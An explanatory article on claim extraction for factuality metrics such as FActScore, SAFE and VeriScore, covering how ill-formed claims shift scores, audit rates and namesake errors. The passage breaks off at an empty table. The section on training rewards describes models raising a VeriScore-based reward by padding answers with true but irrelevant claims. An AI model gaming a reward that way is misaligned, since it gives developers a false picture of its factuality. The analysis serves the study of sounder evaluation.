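# Repairing Ill-Formed Claims in Factuality Evaluation

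## How does a factuality score depend on the claims extracted from an answer?

Factuality evaluation measures how closely a large language model's text agrees with a trusted body of evidence, such as Wikipedia or web search results. A paragraph is harder to grade than a one-word reply because a single sentence can be partly true and partly false. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found such mixtures in 40% of ChatGPT's sentences. Like most later systems, it handles them by splitting the text into short statements, checking each one separately and reporting the share that the evidence supports.

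A language model, the *extractor*, breaks the text under evaluation, the *answer*, into short statements called *claims*. A *verifier*, usually also a language model, judges whether the evidence supports each claim. The extractor may produce a claim that omits a condition it needs to be true, states something the answer never stated, or repeats another claim. *Repair* means revising, removing or merging such claims before scoring. How much repair can achieve depends on how far a bad claim can move the score, which can mostly be worked out by arithmetic.

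### The pipeline on one invented answer

Suppose a user asks about a bridge and a model replies:

> The Orsel Bridge is a steel arch bridge over the River Velle. Ines Falk, who also designed the Orsel Opera House, drew up the plans, and it opened in 1932. It is 310 metres long. Trams crossed it until 1961. It closes to lorries when the river floods.

The first step is *decomposition*. The extractor breaks the five sentences into claims that carry one piece of information each. Some of these come out in a form that makes no sense alone, such as "It opened in 1932". *Decontextualization* rewrites them so that they keep their original meaning when someone reads them without the answer. The result is a list of ten:

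1. The Orsel Bridge is a steel bridge.
2. The Orsel Bridge is an arch bridge.
3. The Orsel Bridge crosses the River Velle.
4. Ines Falk designed the Orsel Bridge.
5. Ines Falk designed the Orsel Opera House.
6. The Orsel Bridge opened in 1932.
7. The Orsel Bridge is 310 metres long.
8. Trams used to cross the Orsel Bridge.
9. Trams stopped crossing the Orsel Bridge in 1961.
10. The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries when the River Velle floods.

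The next step is evidence retrieval, which typically uses each claim as a search query. In the verification step, the verifier compares each claim with the search results. Suppose the evidence confirms eight claims but gives 1934 as the opening year and 290 metres as the length, so the verifier rejects claims 6 and 7. Aggregation then turns the verdicts into a score, here 8 out of 10, or 0.80.

In this design, the verifier receives only a claim and some evidence, so it cannot detect what the extractor dropped from the answer or added to it. The label "unsupported" also covers more than false claims. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had annotators judge 320 claims against Google results. The results contradicted only 9 claims and were inconclusive for 135, in some cases because the claim was too general to tell what it referred to. Their metric counts both groups as unsupported,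 so a vague claim can lower a model's score as much as a false one.

The design goes back to FActScore, which Min and colleagues tested on biographies of 183 people. In that study, human annotators could correct the claims a language model had proposed before other annotators checked them against Wikipedia. The automatic version, built to avoid the cost, dropped both the human correction and the human checking. Even with human annotators, the score depended heavily on the rules for which claims counted. Annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant, for instance because it depended on an unsupported earlier statement, but such claims stayed in the denominator. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, scored 71.5%, but would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant claims, going by the label shares that Min and colleagues report.

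In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search for evidence. As Song and colleagues describe it, SAFE extracts claims with a prompt adapted from FActScore's, revises each claim to resolve vague references, and then checks whether the claim is relevant enough to verify. Song and colleagues' own metric, VeriScore, resolves these references during extraction. Its extractor receives up to three sentences before the one it is processing and one after, and extracts only claims that evidence could verify or refute. *Beyond Precision* (2026) still uses VeriScore's extraction procedure. *EAVer* (2026) trains a single model to replace fixed pipelines, and cites FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore as examples of them.

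### Factual precision and F1@K

Let S be the number of supported claims and N the number of unsupported ones. *Factual precision* is

P = S / (S + N).

Every claim has the same weight, so the claim that the Orsel Bridge is a steel bridge counts as much as the claim about the year it opened. Min and colleagues list equal weighting among their assumptions, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the metric, restates it. Min and colleagues also assume that pieces of information in the knowledge source do not conflict or overlap, but their definition does not require this of the claims. If a list repeats a fact, the formula counts it each time.

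Precision alone favours short answers, since a model that states one safe fact scores 1.0. SAFE therefore added a recall term. Someone chooses a number K of supported claims that a full answer ought to contain, and recall is

R = min(S/K, 1).

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R), or zero if the evidence supports no claims. With K = 10, the bridge answer has P = 0.80, R = 0.80 and F1@10 = 0.80.

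Precision and F1@64 can rank models differently. *HalluLens* (2025) reports results on SAFE's prompts in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

K usually depends on the extractor as well. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all models' answers in a given domain, so an extractor that writes longer lists raises the number of supported claims every model needs for full recall. K also depends on which models are included. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rescored the same biographies with values of K from different pools of models. The F1@K of their untrained base model fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29. The low value of K came from a pool with five variants of a model that answered in a few words. Wan, Tan and colleagues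 (2025), in *FaStfact*, call the dependence of K on the pipeline's own output circular and propose a different recall formula.

### What can be wrong with a claim

*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a revision step to SAFE's pipeline. The prompt for that step lists three defects whose definitions are useful well beyond that system.

A *dependent claim* is one that a reader cannot correctly understand without the rest of the answer. In Liu and colleagues' main example, an answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. The extracted claim included the fall in price but omitted the condition about jewellery demand.

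A *hallucinated claim* is an extracted claim that the answer does not support, whether or not it is true. For example, if the extractor adds that Ines Falk grew up in Orsel and nothing in the answer supports this, the claim is hallucinated even if she did grow up there.

A *self-duplicated claim* repeats information within itself. A clear example, in Liu and colleagues' screenshot of their annotation tool, is the claim that data from the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances is from the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances.

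Self-duplication, where a claim restates itself, is easy to confuse with duplication across claims. A *duplicate claim* repeats content that another claim in the list already states. On the same annotation screen, two consecutive rows contain the identical statement that the remaining 90% of households hold around 27% of the country's wealth. Each row is fine on its own, so the repetition can't be detected from the revision prompt, which contains only one claim at a time. The two defects should also affect the score differently. A self-duplicating claim can hardly fail verification, so it will tend to add a supported claim, while a duplicate gets the same verdict as its original. Wan and colleagues classify tautologies as unverifiable and reserve "redundant" for overlap between claims, so counts of "redundant" or "duplicated" claims from different papers may not be comparable.

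The categories also overlap. Another row on the screen contains the claim that the households reported by the survey hold approximately 39% of national wealth. In the answer, that figure was for the richest 1%. One annotator could reasonably call the claim dependent because it lost a qualifier, and another could call it hallucinated because it doesn't appear in the answer.

The list of extracted claims can also have missing or uncheckable claims. A *missing claim* is checkable content that no extracted claim captures, such as a causal link between two sentences. Uncheckable claims are opinions or hypotheticals that no evidence could settle, and Song and colleagues point out that extracting them can unfairly penalize a model.

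### How far a defect can move the score

Take n sound claims with support rate p, meaning that the evidence supports a share p of them. Let d defective claims with support rate q join the list. There are now pn + qd supported claims among n + d, and precision changes by

(pn + qd)/(n + d) − p = (q − p) × d/(n + d).

The fraction d/(n + d) is the share of defective claims in the final list. Since q − p lies between −1 and 1, precision can shift by at most that share. If q equals p, the defective claims don't change precision, however many there are. Measuring their effect therefore requires both the number of defective claims and how often the verifier accepts them compared with the good ones.

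Defective claims can lower an accurate model's precision more than they can raise it, while the opposite is true for an inaccurate model. Precision can rise by at most (1 − p) times the defective share and fall by at most p times that share. If a tenth of the claims are defective, a model with p = 0.80 can gain at most 2 points or lose up to 8. With the same defective share, a model with p = 0.35, about the level of Amatya and colleagues' base model on biographies, can gain at most 6.5 points or lose up to 3.5.

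Dependent claims usually replace a sound claim instead of adding to the list, so the formula changes slightly. Suppose m of T claims are dependent. The verifier accepts a share q of them, and it would have accepted a share r had the claims kept their context. The score then shifts by (q − r) × m/T. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so the score can be correct even when several verdicts are wrong.

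The table shows how much the score changes when the bridge answer stays the same and only the list of claims differs from row to row.

| Change to the claim list | Supported / total | Precision | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8/10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two extra copies of true claims | 10/12 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Two extra copies of a false claim | 8/12 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| One unsupported invented claim | 8/11 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
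| One dependent claim, wrongly rejected | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One dependent claim, wrongly accepted | 9/10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Claim 10 could be wrongly rejected if it lost its condition and read "The Orsel Bridge closes to lorries", because any web page about the morning traffic would be evidence against it. Claim 6 could be wrongly accepted if it had stayed "It opened in 1932", because a search might return a cinema that opened that year.

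If an extractor lists ten claims and eight are true, precision is 0.80. Adding two copies of a true claim raises precision by 3 points, while adding two copies of a false one lowers it by 13. With K = 10, the true copies raise F1@K by 11 points because they also increase recall. If the extractor wrote every claim twice, precision would stay at 0.80 but F1@K would rise to 0.89, unless K was set from the same extractor's output and doubled too.

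Splitting one fact into redundant claims changes any score that is a share of claims, unless the fragments pass as often as the other claims do. Fragments of a true statement pass more often, so splitting it raises the score. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a system for checking biomedical answers, found that its extractor sometimes splits facts this way. Its error analysis treats the splitting as harmless to answer-level metrics because both fragments remain verifiable, but verifiable fragments can still change the share of claims that pass.

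### Rankings and training rewards

A factuality score is supposed to describe the model that wrote the answer, but all of the changes in the table come from the extractor and still count for or against that model. Even the same extractor can produce different claims from the same answer. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two runs produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changes with the decomposition method, and that the methods with higher scores did not necessarily produce better decompositions. *EAVer* deals with this problem by grading the extracted claims separately, against a reference list, before considering any verdicts.

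Defective claims can change the ranking of models when they affect some models more than others. If a share s of every model's claims is defective, with the same support rate q, a model's precision p becomes (1 − s)p + sq. Differences between models are multiplied by 1 − s, and the order stays the same. For example, if the extractor invents 10% of each model's claims and these are unsupported, precisions of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.72 and 0.63. But if the better model writes long, involved sentences that lead the extractor to invent 20% of its claims, against 5% for the plainer model, the scores become 0.64 and about 0.67, and the order reverses. A defect rate that looks tolerable on average can therefore still spoil a comparison if it depends on a model's writing style.

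The stakes rise when the score becomes a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) builds such a reward from VeriScore's counts. With F supported claims out of T, it is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, else 0),

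where λ and μ are weights. An otherwise well-formed answer like the one about the bridge would get 8/11, or 0.73, from the first term. Two extra copies of true claims raise that to 10/13, or 0.77, and the second term goes up as well. A model in training cannot edit the claim list. It can, however, learn to write the sort of text from which the extractor makes a favourable one. As late as May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used this VeriScore reward as a baseline for its own method.

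Amatya and colleagues retrained a model on this reward, using about a tenth of the original training steps, and found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. In one response, from a run without the judge's term, the model wrote that it had no information about a garden designer, then explained what garden designers do. This response scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. These results are good evidence that the loophole exists, but weaker evidence that training taught the model to use it, because 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, at the bottom of the 36% to 46% range across all the methods that answered at length.

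*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes the same weakness in terms of a penalty. If the penalty is the share of claims that are hallucinated in the ordinary sense, meaning false or unsupported by evidence, a model can lower it by adding many correct but low-value statements without correcting its errors. The paper calls this "Redundancy-Induced Dilution". In the formula above, it is the case where q is close to 1 and the model can make d arbitrarily large.

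One response has been to train without extracting claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Their 8-billion-parameter model hallucinated less with this reward than with a VeriScore reward, and it lost 1.4% rather than 22.8% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of bad claims, because the new reward is also all-or-nothing. Chen and colleagues still used a language model to extract claims when they measured hallucination rates on long answers, which they computed as one minus factual precision, so bad claims can still affect those rates.

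## How common are ill-formed claims?

Published estimates of the share of ill-formed claims range from about 1% to 68%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the audits rather than from how well the extractors work. The auditors counted different defects in different kinds of text, and some checked claims by hand while others used a model as judge. The extractors also relied on models spanning about three years.

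### Two audits of SAFE

Liu and colleagues ran an annotation study on SAFE before building their own system. They picked 14 prompts at random from FactBench, a collection of real users' questions to chatbots, and took answers from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. SAFE extracted 451 claims from these answers, and four annotators with research experience in fact-checking judged each one. By their merged labels, 12.68% of the claims (about 57) were dependent.

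Of the dependent claims, 51% had lost a condition, as in the gold example, and 38% had an ambiguous entity. Another 6% left out one side of a comparison, as in "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor", where it is unclear what the processor is older than. A repair step that only replaces pronouns and vague names would miss more than half of these claims. However, the annotators counted quoted sources as conditions, not just "if" clauses, so a claim that dropped "according to a 2023 survey" could count as dependent even though any reader would understand it.

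The rule for merging the four sets of labels also pushes the rate up. A claim counted as dependent if two annotators marked it, or if one marked it with high confidence. Liu and colleagues chose this rule so that faults would still be counted when inattentive annotators missed them, but it also lets one over-strict annotator get a sound claim counted as dependent. If each of the four independently and confidently mismarked 2% of the sound claims, the merged labels would be wrong for almost 8% of them. The reported agreement doesn't rule this out. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged 0.73, but this was the agreement between each annotator and merged labels that included that annotator's own votes.

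The same study found 1.24 missing claims per answer, compared with an average of 24.5 extracted. A claim counted as missing if a majority of annotators judged it so. They looked only for relations of time, cause or condition, and only in the parts of each answer that an algorithm had marked as matching no extracted claim word for word. The count would therefore exclude any plain fact that SAFE missed, such as a date of birth.

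Wan and colleagues found a much higher rate in a much smaller sample. They judged 39 of the 57 claims (68%) that SAFE had extracted from a single 19-sentence answer to be faulty. The question came from LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, and the answer explained the difference between a priori knowledge, which rests on reason, and a posteriori knowledge, which rests on experience. Clearly faulty claims include "The implications are significant", which no evidence could settle, and the tautology "A truth are considered to be necessarily true". SAFE's relevance check also removed the definition of a priori knowledge, arguably the main point of the answer.

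Other verdicts are open to dispute. Wan and colleagues mark as redundant the claims that a priori knowledge is justified using reason and that it is justified using logic, as well as the claims that 2+2=4 is a mathematical truth and that people consider it necessarily true. An auditor who wanted one piece of information per claim would keep all four. Missing claims, their third class of failure, also don't fit well in a share of extracted claims, since they were never extracted, and the paper gives no breakdown of the 39. The inspection is a useful catalogue of what can go wrong, but the 68% comes from one answer, so it can't serve as an error rate for SAFE.

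### VeriScore and later extractors

For VeriScore, Wan and colleagues used a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, instead of hand inspection. They gave it the questions, answers and claims from a quarter of their benchmark, and it sorted the failures into types. Redundant claims were the most common type. In a separate pass, the judge reported 9.5 missing claims for every 100 extracted from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and 18.7 for every 100 extracted from GPT-4o's answers.

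The second set of numbers is questionable. For each of the four models that wrote the answers, the judge attributed more than half of the missing claims to removal by a relevance check, which SAFE has but VeriScore does not. At best, the judge was describing sentences that VeriScore's extractor had skipped as uncheckable, as its instructions require, so some of these omissions may not be errors.

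The same paper reports a much larger human audit of FaStFact itself, which extracts claims from chunks of several sentences instead of one sentence at a time. Ten annotators reviewed its claims for 400 answers, revising ambiguous claims, removing redundant ones and adding missing ones. On average, they left 14.8 claims per answer unchanged, revised 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. They therefore revised 5.5% of the extracted claims, removed 7.3%, and added about 13 for every 100 extracted. These are probably low estimates, because people editing a finished list may accept claims they wouldn't have written themselves.

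Two other papers report even lower rates. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for estimating how confident a model is in each claim it makes. Before the comparison, two authors checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 answers. Three answers were biographies, and the rest were short accounts of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The two authors judged 409 claims faithful to the answer and 397 understandable alone. The other 13 were correct but needed the surrounding text, for instance to tell who "he" was. The extraction missed only 3 claims.

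Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained *VeriFastScore*, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, on VeriScore's output to extract and verify all the claims in an answer in one pass. The first author alone checked 401 claims that the model extracted from 21 answers, and found none that it had invented. About 1% were ill-formed, meaning that they had changed in meaning when context was lost. Roughly 10% were uncheckable because the answer had left out a name, a date or some other detail. Those are not dependent claims in the sense used here, because the missing detail is not in the rest of the answer either.

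Finding no invented claims among 401 does not prove that the extractor never invents any. Even if the claims were independent, a true rate of 0.7% would produce a sample with no invented claims about one time in twenty, and claims from the same answer are not independent. The recurring faults that Rajendhran and colleagues noticed also include claims that join unrelated clauses into a cause and effect that the answer never asserted. VeriScore, which supplied the training data, also makes this mistake. In one of their examples, an answer says that unpredictable weather is a challenge in rainforests and can bring sudden rainstorms, and VeriScore extracts "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms". Either no such claim was in the sample of 401, or the checker accepted a claim as grounded when its parts appeared somewhere in the answer.

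Omissions were much more common. The model missed claims in 29% of the answers, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

### Peer reviews and requirements documents

Extractors do worse on some kinds of text other than chatbot explanations of a topic. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) extracted claims from reviews of papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, to check each claim against the paper under review. The extractors were two small general-purpose models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma, and Fenice, which relies on grammatical analysis. OpenAI's o4-mini scored whether the claims were self-contained. Qwen3-4B got 0.52 out of 1, Fenice 0.36 and Gemma 0.33.

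These scores probably overstate the practical damage. The judge penalized unresolved references such as "the method" or "Figure 1". Those would be of little use in a web search, but this system's only evidence is a single paper, where "Figure 1" has one meaning and "the method" usually does too. It is also unclear how well o4-mini's standard for self-containment matches a person's, because a single human annotator in the same study checked a different judge, the one that decided whether two claims were equivalent. Atomicity scores, which measure whether a claim makes exactly one assertion, were lower for two of the three extractors, at 0.45 for Qwen3-4B and 0.31 for Fenice. This may be partly because reviewers tend to put an observation, a complaint and a request in one sentence.

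In *ReqGenX*, Ayon, Fahmi and colleagues (2026) had several language models break seven software requirements documents into short statements. For most combinations of document and model, fewer than 3% of the statements lacked support in the source, but the share of the source that the statements covered ranged from 35.6% to 93.5%. An extractor can therefore be almost entirely faithful and still omit more than half of a document, and counting invented claims would not detect the omission. The 3% figure was measured after a second model had reviewed each set of statements for bad splits, overlaps and gaps, and sets that failed had been revised.

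### Why the rates disagree

The human audits look more consistent when their counts are separated by defect. The table gives rates per 100 extracted claims, and a dash means the auditors did not count that defect separately.

| Audit and extractor | Unclear or ambiguous | Lost condition or context | Redundant | Invented or wrong | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, SAFE | 4.8 | 6.5 | – | – | 5.1 |
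| Wan and colleagues, FaStFact | 5.5 | – | 7.3 | – | 12.8 |
| Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | – | – | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Rajendhran and colleagues, VeriFastScore | – | about 1 | – | 0 | – |

The three rates for unclear claims lie between 3% and 6%, although the extractors differ a good deal. Liu and colleagues' total is higher mainly because they also looked for lost conditions. Bouchard and colleagues asked whether a reader could interpret each claim alone, and the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% passes that test even though it has lost its condition. It would have failed only if the checkers had also judged it unfaithful to the answer. Their 3.2% rate is therefore not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Flash keeps conditions better than SAFE did. The last two audits also did not count redundancy, the most common failure in Wan and colleagues' analysis of VeriScore,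 so their low rates do not show how common it is.

Auditors also disagree about which faults to blame on the extractor. Wan and colleagues call a claim ambiguous if it lacks a relevant time or place, even if the answer never gave one. By that standard, the audit of VeriFastScore would have reported a rate of about 11% instead of 1%. Wan and colleagues also count subjective claims as failures. Song and colleagues point out that SAFE follows FActScore in extracting everything in a sentence, whether or not it can be checked, so part of the 68% reflects a design choice.

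Two results in Liu and colleagues' paper show most clearly how the judge and the choice of answers affect the measured rate. In a later comparison, SAFE's rate of dependent claims was 56.7%, more than four times the rate in the annotation study, even though the same two models had written the answers. This time GPT-4o was the judge, and it judged answers in which it had already found many faults. If GPT-4o tended to flag claims wrongly, those errors could have helped select an answer and then been counted again in SAFE's rate.

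By a rough calculation, the judge, GPT-4o, accounts for perhaps 10 of the 44 percentage points of the increase, and choosing difficult answers accounts for most of the rest. In a pilot test, GPT-4o caught 62.5% of the faults that the human annotators had marked, with a kappa of 0.34. If both figures held for the 451 claims in the annotation study, GPT-4o would have flagged about 23% of them as dependent, and about two in three of those flags would have been false alarms. This is only an approximation, because the pilot figures pool dependent and missing claims.

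The human edits to FaStFact's claims help show the effect of the text, because the extractor was the same throughout. Annotators revised 1.5% of the claims from answers to general fact-seeking questions, 6.1% of those from biographies, and 9.8% of those from answers to ExpertQA, whose long questions describe situations in specialist fields. The share they removed as redundant was highest, at 9.5%, for open-ended tasks such as essay writing, where the answers averaged 52 sentences. Bouchard and colleagues' low rates come from answers that each describe one named subject, so they may not hold for answers in which conditions and comparisons matter.

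Peerify comes closest to the opposite comparison, running different extractors on the same text. Against a reference list of claims, the three extractors described above had a precision of 0.87 to 0.89, while o4-mini and GPT-5-mini reached 0.99. The larger models also missed fewer claims, with o4-mini recovering 82% of the reference list and Qwen3-4B 59%. The paper credits the reference list to o4-mini in one place and to GPT-5-mini in another, so one of those two models' scores partly reflects agreement with its own output. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues did not score o4-mini or GPT-5-mini on self-containment, where the other three did badly.

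The authors' interests may also affect the counts. The two papers that report high rates for SAFE each introduce a rival to it, while Bouchard and colleagues and Rajendhran and colleagues vouched for extractors that their own results depend on. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but an auditor could have settled many of the decisions either way.

The figures for SAFE are the most dated. Liu and colleagues ran it on a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo when they compared extractors, and presumably in the annotation study too. VeriFastScore is built on a model from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-4B date from 2025. None of the human audits covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, which may well do better. Old rates can still describe current practice, however, because extraction runs over every sentence and people often use a cheap model for it. Daghighfarsoodeh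 and colleagues (2026) built their benchmark with Qwen3-4B even though they had measured o4-mini and GPT-5-mini as better extractors, partly because the larger models cost between 11 and 29 cents per review.

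## How does a claim that lacks its context distort the verdict?

Missing context affects a factuality score only when it changes the verifier's verdict, and often it doesn't. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of a claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency with a split decision to halt the Florida recount. The claim doesn't name the court, but only the US Supreme Court fits the description, so a search should find the right evidence anyway.

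Missing context can make a verdict wrong in two ways. The shortened claim may lead the search to evidence about something else. Or the search may find the right evidence, but that evidence supports a different verdict on the shortened claim than on the full one.

### Wrong evidence, or the right evidence read differently

Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate the retrieval problem with an invented sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles, in which Jane Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might shorten this to "John Smith supports government regulations", which looks complete. But a search for it could return articles in which Smith opposes regulating AI or healthcare. The verifier would then reject the claim, even though nothing in those articles contradicts the original sentence.

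Evidence about the wrong entity can also make a false claim pass. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) describes an answer that credits the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Evidence about a different Ann Jansson appears to confirm the claim. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" doesn't solve the problem, because the claim must also specify which Ann Jansson.

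The other kind of error can happen even when the search works well. Another of Gunjal and Durrett's examples is the claim that all taxes must be paid by April 15, which needs the words "in the US". If the search returned a list of tax deadlines by country, the list would support the full claim but contradict the short one, which covers every country.

VeriFact's claim about the gold price, which lost its condition about jewellery demand, can fail in the opposite direction. A forecast that rising interest rates will cut the price by 30% would support the claim, so the verifier could accept it without any evidence about jewellery.

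Losing context can make a claim weaker or stronger, which partly determines the errors a verifier can make. If Smith supported regulation on the podcast, he supports it in at least one setting, so on a loose reading the short claim follows from the full one. Any evidence for the full claim should therefore support the short one too. A verifier can wrongly accept a weakened claim on the right evidence, but a careful verifier will wrongly reject it only if the search missed that evidence. The tax claim became stronger when it lost its country, so a verifier can reject it even after finding the right page.

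An extractor has no general rule for which words it can safely drop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered under which splitting a claim preserves its truth.

How often each kind of error occurs probably depends on the evidence source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested a fact-checker in a setting where evidence was easy to find, and a single search returned all the reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still made 62 errors, 56 of them with that evidence available. Retrieval errors may be more common for claims that have lost their context, which the study did not examine, because those claims give a search less to go on. Still, the results suggest that better retrieval alone won't prevent wrong verdicts.

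### What goes missing

The table gives an example of each kind of missing context and one way the verdict could go wrong. The first three examples come from Liu and colleagues' prompt for detecting dependent claims. SAF stands for sustainable aviation fuel.

| Missing context | Extracted claim | What the claim needed | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | They reduce emissions | That "they" are SAFs | Accepted on evidence about some other technology |
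| Comparison | SAFs reduce emissions by 80% | Compared with jet fuels | Rejected because a page uses a different baseline |
| Time and source | The US top 1% net worth is about $10 million | As of 2023, and the name of the study | Rejected because a later estimate is higher |
| Condition | The price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more | If demand for gold jewellery disappeared | Accepted on a forecast that has nothing to do with jewellery |

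Missing dates are a particular problem for reused benchmarks. A claim that gives someone's 2023 net worth but omits the year can pass when someone first runs the evaluation and fail two years later, although neither the answer nor the claim has changed.

Sometimes the context is still in the list of claims, but the verifier can't use it because it judges each claim separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. RefChecker, a system that extracts subject–relation–object triples, turns this into one triple for the population, another for the year and a third for the exclusion. The verifier may then reject the population triple because it finds a higher figure that includes the overseas departments.

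### True claims about the wrong people

Shared names can greatly raise a score, because each claim may be true of someone with that name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936, which is true of a swimmer with that name, and died in 1970, which is true of a Dick Hanley known for American football. A reader would think the biography describes one man, but it combines two. It has a FActScore of 100% because Wikipedia supports each claim separately.

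This time the mistake was in the answer, and splitting the answer into claims hid it. The claim "Dick Hanley died in 1970" has no pronoun to resolve and no obvious gap. To detect the mistake, the verifier would need the context that the same paragraph gives his birth year as 1936.

Chiang and Lee's corrected metric, D-FActScore, leaves the wording of the claims alone and restricts the evidence instead:

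1. A language model extracts the claims, as in FActScore.
2. The claims are sorted into groups, with two claims in the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same person.
3. Each group is matched to the Wikipedia page of the person who fits it best.
4. The verifier checks the claims in a group against that page only.

If a biography has n claims in groups G₁, G₂ and so on, and sᵢ is the number of claims in Gᵢ that the matched page supports, then

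D-FActScore = (s₁ + s₂ + …) / n.

D-FActScore has the same denominator as FActScore, but it doesn't count a claim as supported if the only support is a page about a different person with the same name. One biography in the study mixed three men called John Hemming, including an explorer and a physics graduate, and scored 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. A paragraph that clearly distinguishes two people with the same name isn't penalized, because each person gets a separate group of claims and a separate page.

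To measure the effect, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave the models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Difference | People a reader would identify | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
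| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 16.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. ChatGPT usually kept the namesakes apart, while Llama tended to merge them into one person. The correction also reversed the order of the two weaker models, with Llama 2.9 points ahead of Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points behind on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama copying sentences from the retrieved passages, which makes each claim easy to support but doesn't separate the people.

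An automatic version, which uses GPT-3.5 to group the claims, ranked the three models in the same order as the human scores did, but its scores were up to 8 points higher. When Chiang and Lee ran it on all 500 names, Vicuna-7b had the lowest FActScore of five models, at 90.0. After the correction, it scored 87.7, higher than the Llama models with 13 billion parameters (86.0) and 70 billion (86.4).

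These differences are probably much larger than they would be for ordinary questions, because Chiang and Lee chose only names that several people share. The correction is easiest to apply on Wikipedia, where each person has a page. On the open web, someone would first have to work out which pages are about which namesake.

Gunjal and Durrett took 726 human-labelled claims from the same collection of biographies and had a small verifier check them against the pages of all the namesakes. They counted a judgement as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a supported claim, relied on the right person's page. When the claims had no added context, the verifier judged 77.5% of the supported claims correctly but only 22.4% of the unsupported ones. It wrongly accepted 12.4% of all the claims and wrongly rejected 1.8%, so it would have overstated precision by 10.6 points.

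Missing context can't account for all of that figure. When Gunjal and Durrett used three methods to add context to the claims, the share wrongly accepted fell only to between 9.8% and 10.9%. Either many of the rewritten claims were still ambiguous or the verifier was too lenient, and both are plausible.

### Comparing verdicts with and without context

The examples so far show that errors run both ways, but not how often they occur in ordinary answers. Metropolitansky and Larson designed a test to measure this. They argue that people's judgements of whether a claim is complete are subjective and a poor guide to whether it will cause trouble in fact-checking. "The court" looks incomplete and is harmless, while the John Smith claim looks fine and isn't. Their test therefore compares verdicts:

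1. A language model writes a full version of the claim, adding as much context as it can from the question and the surrounding text. The full version must entail the original. If there is nothing to add, the test ends here.
2. The system searches for evidence for the short claim and, separately, for the full version.
3. A verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If it accepts the short claim, it also checks whether the short claim's evidence supports the full version.

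For the John Smith claim, the full version would add that Smith expressed this support in the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. If a search for the short claim finds only his opposition to AI regulation and a search for the full claim finds the podcast, the verifier rejects the short claim and accepts the full one.

Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to 49,791 claims from a set of Microsoft Copilot answers. They extracted the claims with four methods, all running on GPT-4o: SAFE, VeriScore, their own Claimify, and DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The test has seven possible results. Each pair of percentages in the table lists Google first and Bing second.

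| Result | Claimify | DnD | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
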